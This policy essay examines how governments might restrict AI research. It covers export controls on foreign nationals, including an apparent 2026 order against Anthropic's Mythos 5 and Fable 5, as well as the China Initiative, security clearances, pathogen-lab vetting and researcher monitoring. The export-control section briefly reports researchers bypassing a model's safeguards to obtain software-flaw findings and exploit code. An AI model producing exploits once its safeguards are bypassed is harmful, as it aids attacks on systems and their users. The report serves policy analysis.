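A government can also let its own citizens share a discovery while keeping it from foreigners. American export law has long restricted some industrial technology this way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its two newest models. Checking a passport is much faster than investigating a person, but nationality does little to predict what someone will do, and much of American AI research depends on people from other countries.

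### How a conversation becomes an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover both goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an engineer in California explains such information to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. Showing the colleague source code is also a deemed export, but handing over compiled code, which the rules call object code, is not.

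The rule covers everyone in the country except citizens, green-card holders and protected people such as refugees. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), an employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's country. An employer may therefore need a licence to show a design to a Chinese engineer but not to show it to a German one.

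A person's country is where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an Indian who becomes British counts as British, even if they keep their Indian passport. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the separate American rules on arms count every citizenship a person has ever held.

The employer applies for the licence, and each application can cover only one person. It includes:

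- the employee's passport, visa and work permit
- a letter explaining what the employee will do, where, and with which technology
- a full history of education, jobs, publications and military service, with an explanation for any gaps
- a plan to stop other unlicensed foreigners from seeing the technology.

The bureau's policy is to approve the application if the employer accepts its conditions and the bureau sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong people. The employer must then report on the employee's immigration status every year. If the employee leaves, the employer must also report why and where they went, if it knows. So an ordinary job can put someone under continuing government observation even though nobody suspects them of anything.

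Employers sometimes go further than the law requires. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that the company's export checks had required green-card holders to show foreign passports before starting work. The export rules didn't apply to those workers.

The exemptions are generous to universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* exempts published information, the results of fundamental research, and the content of courses listed in a university's catalogue. A university group that discovered an efficient learning algorithm and intended to publish it could usually discuss it with foreign students without a licence. A company that kept the same discovery secret would not be exempt, but it would need a licence only if the government had listed that kind of technology or had written to the company to require one.

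### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations to use in defending computer systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The text, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

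The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers. Even some analysts at the NSA lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

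Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger, saying that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no leading company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same exploit demonstration.

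Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an expert who said the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because a foreign military intelligence service might obtain an item. It concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to a nurse in Canada and an intelligence officer in Beijing.

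It is also doubtful that using a model remotely is an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on millions of such answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

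The department also advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies still rely on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

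The government would have a better case for restricting the weights themselves. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that ordinary users never receive the weights, so this narrower control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might then have to do without some of the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards. The order's legal basis was therefore stronger against the company's own staff, who had done nothing wrong, than against the unknown users abroad whom officials feared.

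More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. One adviser told Bloomberg Government that such a broad restriction could split security teams that depend on non-citizens and slow their repairs. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the government had not restricted comparable models and that the order threatened the free-speech principle EFF had defended in the encryption cases of the 1990s. It also suspected that the order was another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

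The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

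In return, Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on rules for releasing future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

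No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the models were available again. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, said other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary process for new releases. Foreign researchers at AI companies could lose access to their own work again with no more warning than they had in June.

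### The China Initiative

The United States has also tried prosecution. In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage and trade secret theft. The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so the best count comes from journalists at *MIT Technology Review*, who built a database from court records in 2021.

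| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| Individuals charged | 148 |
| Of Chinese heritage | 130 |
| Convicted or pleaded guilty by late 2021 | 40 |
| Cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 |
| Cases about "research integrity" | 23 |

The low number of convictions partly reflects defendants who were abroad and never stood trial. But the research cases went badly for the government even when the defendant was in court. In most of them, prosecutors accused academics of failing to tell American grant agencies about Chinese jobs or funding. Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, was acquitted in September 2021, after an FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had used false information to put Hu on a no-fly list. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the ties in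 question. The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent.

Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security prosecutions, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. He said he had found no evidence of prejudice in the department's decisions, but accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department continued to prosecute espionage without using the name.

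In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published the largest survey of the initiative's effects. They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had felt pressure to leave the country, and 45% of those who had previously won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. In the same paper, they found that the number of Chinese-descent scientists leaving American institutions rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and that the rise sped up after 2018. The pandemic and better jobs in China could explain some of the increase.

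Ruixue Jia and colleagues addressed this problem with a comparison group. They studied American life scientists during a parallel campaign in which the National Institutes of Health asked universities to investigate researchers' foreign ties. Scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China became less productive, mainly as measured by citations, than similar scientists who had collaborated with colleagues elsewhere. This is stronger evidence that suspicion harmed research than the survey provides, although Covid-19 may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

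Some politicians want the initiative back. The House passed a bill to create a successor in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2025, House appropriators called for the initiative's return. The Trump administration has wavered on Chinese students. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later, President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

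### Britain's approval scheme

Since 2007 Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme has required many foreign postgraduate students in subjects relevant to weapons to obtain a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa. These subjects include much of computer science and engineering. In 2021 the government extended the scheme to visiting and employed researchers. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other allies are exempt, so nationality determines who must apply. Officials then look at each applicant's studies, work, publications, funding and proposed research.

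Refusals used to be very rare. The Foreign Office turned down 13 scientists and postgraduate students in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures obtained by the *Guardian*. The scheme's extension to researchers and to more military technology explains part of the increase, and the rest suggests that officials became stricter. An applicant can ask the Foreign Office to reconsider, but no independent tribunal hears the case, and the office seldom gives detailed reasons. A court can review whether the decision was lawful, but this is of limited use to a student whose course starts in a month.

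The scheme is still milder than the American alternatives in some respects. It screens people individually, before they have moved their families or spent years on a project, and a refusal is not a criminal accusation. Its main gap is that it does not cover British citizens or exempt foreigners. A Dutch bill would also set up a screening scheme for sensitive research.

### What a passport predicts

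The case for excluding researchers by nationality starts with real spying. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. In 2022 an American judge sentenced Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine designs, partly by inviting engineers from American companies to give talks in China. Xu returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later.

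A home government can also pressure people who have no wish to spy. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends abroad, but a government can threaten someone's parents even without a clear law. A researcher with close family in China may find it harder to refuse a request from the state than one without, however loyal they are to their employer.

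Even so, very few of the people a nationality rule excludes are spies. If all 148 people charged under the China Initiative were guilty, and ten times as many escaped detection, there would be 1,628 offenders. About 277,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 2023–24, so even if every offender had been one of them, the rule would exclude about 170 people for each offender. The real ratio would be higher, because many defendants were not students and some had never lived in America.

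Excluding researchers by nationality also misses some people who pose a risk. A Chinese researcher who becomes Canadian faces the same pressure through relatives as before, but the deemed-export rule then treats the researcher as Canadian. American citizens can sell secrets too. And nationality has almost no bearing on the risk that somebody will build a dangerous system on a home computer, as distinct from the risk that a rival state will steal one.

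A rule against foreigners would clearly remove a large share of the AI researchers working in the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, since some of these people have become citizens. Most Chinese researchers also seem to want to stay. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

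Excluding Chinese researchers would not leave China short of experts. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Researchers the United States turned away would add to China's supply.

American courts would probably tolerate much of this. They apply strict scrutiny to government decisions based on race or ancestry, but since *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976) they have given Congress and the president wide freedom to treat non-citizens differently. The protection against decisions based on ancestry is weaker than it looks, because officials who suspect foreign nationals usually suspect citizens of the same ancestry too. Gang Chen, for example, had been an American citizen for about two decades when the FBI arrested him.

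## Security clearances for AI researchers

A security clearance is a government decision, made after an investigation, to let a person see classified information. Investigators look at the person's own conduct and ties, so a clearance is a fairer test than citizenship, but it is much slower and more intrusive. The NSA may soon require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and some proposals would also require vetting for people who build or guard the most powerful models.

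### From sponsorship to decision

In the United States, people can't apply for a security clearance on their own. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process* by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, a guide from the research institute RAND, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. Researchers who work alone have no sponsor, so if the law required a clearance for research on learning algorithms, they would have to stop unless the government created a new way to apply.

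*Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (2026) notes that applicants must also be American citizens. Foreigners can get only limited access, and only by special permission, so a general clearance requirement would shut out most of the engineer's foreign colleagues.

The engineer then fills in Standard Form 86, which runs to more than 100 pages. Among other things, it asks about:

- her homes, jobs and education over the past ten years, with people who can confirm them
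- her relatives and in-laws, including their birth dates and citizenship
- her close or continuing contacts with foreigners over the past seven years, her travel, and any property or business abroad
- bankruptcies, unpaid taxes and serious debts
- certain psychiatric diagnoses and hospital stays
- arrests, illegal drug use and treatment for alcohol problems.

If an AI researcher applies for a security clearance, a Chinese co-author she has worked with for years would probably count as a foreign contact. The Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016) says that answering is voluntary, but that the government can't complete the investigation without her answers. A deliberate lie can bring five years in prison. The office estimates that the form takes two and a half hours on average, but it would probably take longer for someone who has to look up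 a decade of addresses and foreign friends.

A new, slightly milder questionnaire asks about marijuana use over the past 90 days instead of the past seven years, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. This would help many Californians, because their state allows marijuana but federal law still bans it. The new form also asks financial questions about the past five years instead of seven. But the government collected only about 300 of the new forms in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

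An investigator checks the engineer's answers against police, credit and other records, and interviews her and people who know her. The investigator may contact her employer even if she has asked the government not to. Officials may also check records on her partner and close family, even though they have not applied for a clearance.

An official at the sponsoring agency then judges her under 13 published guidelines. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers. Few facts disqualify anyone automatically, and officials must consider how serious and recent a problem was. The guidelines test whether a person can keep secrets and resist pressure. None directly concerns whether she would run a dangerous experiment,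 the risk that worries many advocates of AI controls.

Some intelligence agencies use a polygraph, or lie detector, but most agencies don't. In 2003 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. With the accuracy they assumed, a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees.

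### Continuous vetting and old files

After a researcher is cleared, computers regularly check her against databases, a process called continuous vetting. Walsh and colleagues explain that the checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. She must also report worrying behaviour by herself or her colleagues, and submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

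A computer alert leads to further investigation, which can hold up a researcher's career. Companies complained to officials at a meeting that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new project, and that the government gives no reliable date for resolving it, according to ClearanceJobs. The system covers about 984,000 contractor employees.

By its own description, the questionnaire is a permanent document that officials may use in later investigations. An older Defense Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires record offices to destroy favourable investigation reports 15 years after the last action on them. If the engineer's clearance lasts for decades, the government may hold details of her early life until she is old. Agencies can also share her information, without telling her first, with intelligence services and with police at home or abroad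 who are investigating a possible crime.

Security clearance files can also be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to work for China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them, mostly applicants' spouses or partners, had never applied for a clearance themselves. A foreign intelligence service that stole similar files on AI researchers could learn who had debts, which of them had relatives it could threaten, and what they worked on.

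### If the government refuses

William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, was an executive at a military contractor until the Navy withdrew his clearance in 1953 over alleged links to communists. He could not question the informants or see their statements. Without a clearance, he lost his job and ended up as a draughtsman on about a quarter of his old salary. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled for him, but only because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such a procedure.

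President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which still protects contractors' employees. If officials intend to refuse our engineer a clearance, they must give her written reasons, as detailed as national security permits, and a chance to reply. She can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and bring a lawyer at her own expense. She can also question the witnesses against her, with exceptions for secret evidence and confidential informants. If she loses, she can appeal to a board inside the Defense Department. At every stage, officials resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

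Ordinary courts will rarely help a researcher who is refused a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance over old convictions and a drinking problem. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' complaints could not review the reasons for the refusal. It said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might reveal secrets is up to the executive branch.

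*Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, allowed a narrow kind of challenge. The CIA had dismissed a technician after he volunteered that he was gay. The Court held that he could not challenge the director's judgement under the ordinary law on agency decisions, but he could argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. The engineer could therefore try to prove that officials had rejected her for her religion or ancestry, but she would have little chance of persuading a judge simply that they had misjudged her character.

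These precedents fit AI research imperfectly. Egan wanted access to the government's secrets at a government base, while our engineer may want to keep working on her employer's own algorithms. In *Greene*, the Court said the Constitution protects people's freedom to follow a chosen profession from unreasonable government interference. If Congress made clearance a condition of private AI research, courts would have good reason to demand a fuller hearing than *Egan* requires.

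Courts would probably allow many of the clearance questions. *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) concerned 28 people at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. They did not have sensitive jobs, but the government wanted to ask them about treatment for drug use and send open-ended questions to their references. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects private information, and unanimously upheld the checks. It relied partly on the government's role as manager of its own operations and partly on the Privacy Act, which limits disclosure of the answers. The first reason would be weaker if the government questioned employees of a company that neither works for it nor uses its buildings.

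A hearing also doesn't guarantee a fair decision. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He had made powerful enemies by opposing a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. His hearings lasted weeks, but the FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers, and the commission withheld documents from the lawyers. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, because the commission had broken its own rules. An AI researcher who opposes official policy on superintelligence might reasonably worry that the clearance process could be used against them in a similar way.

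### Asking permission to write

Some clearance holders must submit certain writing for official review for the rest of their lives. The duty applies to former employees of the main intelligence agencies and to anyone who has signed the agreement for Sensitive Compartmented Information, an especially restricted kind of secret. It covers writing that might contain or draw on such information, so an engineer who had worked on a secret AI project could have to submit a paper, blog post or novel about it years after changing jobs.

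The Supreme Court upheld this duty in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still ruled against him, six to three and without hearing oral argument, because he had broken his agreement. He had to hand over all his earnings from the book.

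Five former officials challenged the system in *Edgar v. Haines*, arguing that the rules were vague and the reviews slow and arbitrary. One of them, Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for clearance to publish a book on the torture of prisoners. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2021, relying on *Snepp*, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A seven-month wait would be worse for an AI researcher than for a historian, because other groups might publish the same result in the meantime.

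Prepublication review also does little to stop someone determined to publish. In 2020 a judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, the former national security adviser, because booksellers already had copies. The judge thought the government might still win Bolton's profits from the book. A researcher who posts an algorithm online for free has no profits to lose, but could still go to prison for revealing classified information.

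### The cost of clearing 5,000 or 70,000 people

The United States already vets millions of people. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 5.4 million people who were eligible for classified information or a sensitive post in October 2022. Defense Department data reported by ClearanceJobs show about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million had access to classified information. The last official count by level, from 2019, found 1.3 million people with Top Secret clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022).

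A first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee now takes an average of 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days. These averages cover every case, while older figures usually left out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO found that 86% of the timing data it checked for 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of what officials told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the delays.

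The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of federal background investigations and charges other agencies for them. From October 2026, it charges $6,240 for a Top Secret investigation and decision for the Defense Department (DCSA, 2025). Continuous vetting costs $94.80 a year, and enquiries abroad add $990 when a case requires them.

The table applies these figures to two of the groups whose sizes Scher and colleagues estimated: technical staff at top AI companies (5,000) and attendees of top AI conferences (70,000).

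| | 5,000 people | 70,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and decision | $31 million | $437 million |
| Enquiries abroad, if everyone needs them | $5 million | $69 million |
| Continuous vetting, each year | $0.5 million | $6.6 million |
| Working time lost if everyone waits 243 days | 3,300 years | 46,600 years |
| Working time lost if 80% start after 24 days | 930 years | 13,000 years |

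The last row allows for provisional approval. The Performance Accountability Council estimates in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80% of people undergoing vetting can start work before the final decision. Provisional decisions for high-risk posts took an average of 24 days in spring 2026. AI researchers might do worse, because many have foreign contacts for investigators to check.

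The fees are small by the industry's standards, but lost work would cost far more. Even at $300,000 a year per person, 3,300 person-years of lost work would cost about $1 billion, some 30 times the fee for clearing the smaller group. A government could avoid most of this cost by letting current staff keep working during their investigations, but then the people it was worried about would keep their access for most of a year.

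Clearing 70,000 people might also overwhelm the system. DCSA's backlog in the spring of 2026 was either 121,000 or 152,000 cases, depending on which of the council's two reports for that quarter is right. Adding 70,000 would increase it by roughly half, and everyone else seeking a clearance would wait longer. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that hiring and clearance procedures are already too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a crisis. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials hope to speed up the checks with AI, which would make small decisions and pass the results to a human.

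In practice the government could not clear everyone in either group, because both include foreigners and people who work in other countries. The table also leaves out the people applicants must name. If each applicant listed 20 relatives, referees and foreign friends, the smaller programme would put about 100,000 other people in government files and the larger one 1.4 million.

### Twenty years of vetting in pathogen laboratories

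American biologists have been subject to a milder version of clearance since the anthrax letters of 2001. Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that restrict who may handle "select agents", a list of dangerous organisms and toxins that includes anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Anyone who wants access needs a security risk assessment by the FBI. The bureau takes fingerprints and searches databases for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. It doesn't normally interview neighbours or use a polygraph.

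Scientists feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman warned that the rules might hinder research on treatments and vaccines, and so leave the public more vulnerable to disease.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010). They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws, tracking how many appeared, who wrote them and which institutions worked together. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't on the select agent list.

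The field grew after 2002, with more papers published each year, more people writing them and new authors arriving faster. Contrary to some expectations, research didn't become concentrated in a few institutions. American collaboration with foreign scientists increased on Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria. Authors also left the field faster than before, which didn't happen in *Klebsiella* research.

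The largest change was in the number of papers produced per million dollars of American research funding, which fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. Vetting can explain only part of this drop. The same laws also required locks, inventories and inspections. The government greatly increased biodefence funding after the attacks, and some of the money went to new laboratories that would take years to produce papers. The extra money probably also explains much of the field's growth, so the study can't show the effect of vetting alone.

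Even so, the results count against the strongest fears about vetting AI researchers. Scientists will put up with background checks if there is enough money and interesting work. But the higher turnover suggests that some would rather study something else. An AI researcher can also change employers or countries more easily than a biologist who needs a high-security laboratory.

Vetting can also miss the person it is meant to stop. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. An expert panel later found that his psychiatric history should have kept him out of the laboratory, but the officials who approved him had not examined it. Deeper checks might have caught him, but officials would also have had to examine every other researcher's medical records.

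Select-agent rules control access to physical material. A student can read every published paper about anthrax without a security assessment, and needs one only to handle the bacteria. The closest equivalent in AI would be to vet only the people who can copy a dangerous model's weights.

### Vetting by role

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes something close to security clearances for AI companies. It responds to the June order against Anthropic and to reports that officials had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models. Instead of a ban, it proposes matching the checks to what each employee can do.

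Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test models for biological or hacking dangers, would also answer questions about their travel, contacts and financial ties abroad. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Companies could judge them by the government's clearance guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. If 500 people across the industry held such jobs, checking them all at the price of a Top Secret investigation would cost about $3 million.

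This has large advantages over a general clearance requirement. Foreigners could qualify, and most staff could keep their medical and financial history private. Anyone who objected to the deepest checks could move to another job at the same company. Companies are already building the expertise, partly by hiring from American intelligence agencies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

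Vetting is weakest in how it treats people who fail. In California, employers who order certain background reports from an outside firm must get the employee's written permission and let them request a copy. A witness told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want the employee to see the findings. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 offers AI companies federal help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for defined sensitive jobs.

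Under either change, an engineer could lose her job because of statements she can't read, as William Greene did before 1960. Executive Order 10865 would not clearly protect her, since she would have no clearance for the government to refuse. Congress could fix this by entitling her to a written summary of the reasons and an appeal to someone outside the company, with a cleared lawyer to examine any secret evidence. That would slow some decisions, but a programme covering a few hundred people would not involve many.

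In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for intensive vetting and security clearances at leading AI laboratories, along with integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. His main concern was that China would steal model weights or the algorithms behind them.

Vetting only a small group of people works better for protecting model weights than for protecting algorithms. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded machines and list everyone who has access to them. But if a powerful system depended on a short algorithm, anyone who had read a description of it could remember it, and the people needing the closest scrutiny would include some who had already left the company.

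## Monitoring researchers' work and communications

A government that wanted to know what researchers do with an algorithm after they leave a company would have to keep watching them, because vetting can't show this. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues describes how a government might do this monitoring. American law would easily permit some of it, especially inside companies, but officials generally need a judge's approval to read private messages or trace someone's movements.

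### Interviews, job checks and resident auditors

Under Article IX of the draft, governments could track the jobs of people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, whose own governments would supervise to prevent misconduct. The two countries would also supply the auditors for high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A laboratory that maps the brain's wiring might be one such organisation.

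The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also covers researchers' whereabouts, is undated but probably older. It assigns the interviews to an international agency called ISIA. Scher and colleagues assign them to the United States and China, but still mention an "International Superintelligence Agency" once, apparently by oversight. If the website version is older, the drafters dropped the tracking of whereabouts when they revised the text.

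Under Article X, each country would also use its own intelligence services to look for violations. Whistleblowers could ignore their non-disclosure agreements, and member states would offer them and their families asylum. Article IX provides for keeping sensitive information confidential as far as possible, but Article X requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A Canadian researcher's interview answers could therefore reach Chinese intelligence.

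Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, as a precedent for tracking jobs. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less willing.

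This is a good argument for paying AI researchers to do something else. Supporting all 5,000 technical staff at the top companies at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 billion a year. The argument is weaker for monitoring people who have not asked for money, because the Soviet scientists chose to apply for funding and could expect their funders to check on the work.

### What officials can learn without a warrant

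The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect they will find such evidence, and specify what they will search. Wiretaps are harder to get. Under a 1968 law, the judge must also find that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail, and the order lasts at most 30 days unless the judge renews it. The law allows wiretaps only for listed crimes, so Congress would have to add banned AI research to the list.

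Much of the monitoring under Article IX would need no warrant. Agents may follow a researcher down the street, question her colleagues and listen to informants. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use what the union leader Jimmy Hoffa had said in front of an associate who was secretly reporting to the government. Checking where researchers work would also be easy, because American employers must already report each new employee to a state agency, usually within 20 days. But Congress created that system mainly to collect child support and would have to authorise the new use.

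Interviews would be of limited use because researchers can decline to talk to federal agents. A subpoena can force a researcher to appear, but the Fifth Amendment lets her refuse to give answers that could incriminate her. If banned research were a crime, the people who knew most about it would have the most reason to stay silent. The government could compel them to answer by granting immunity, but could not then use their answers to prosecute them.

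### Records held by other companies

A researcher's bank, phone company and email provider hold a lot of information about her. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of people's bank records or the numbers they dial, because they voluntarily gave this information to a company. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining them was a search and generally required a warrant. People can hardly live without a phone, and its location can reveal visits to doctors, political offices and other people's homes. The records also let police look back at the movements of someone they had not suspected at the time.

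The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a geofence warrant, which covers data on every phone near a place at a given time. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data did not count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three.

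The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling, because courts often admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. Google has moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer geofence requests. But NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps still collect locations, and argues that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital records.

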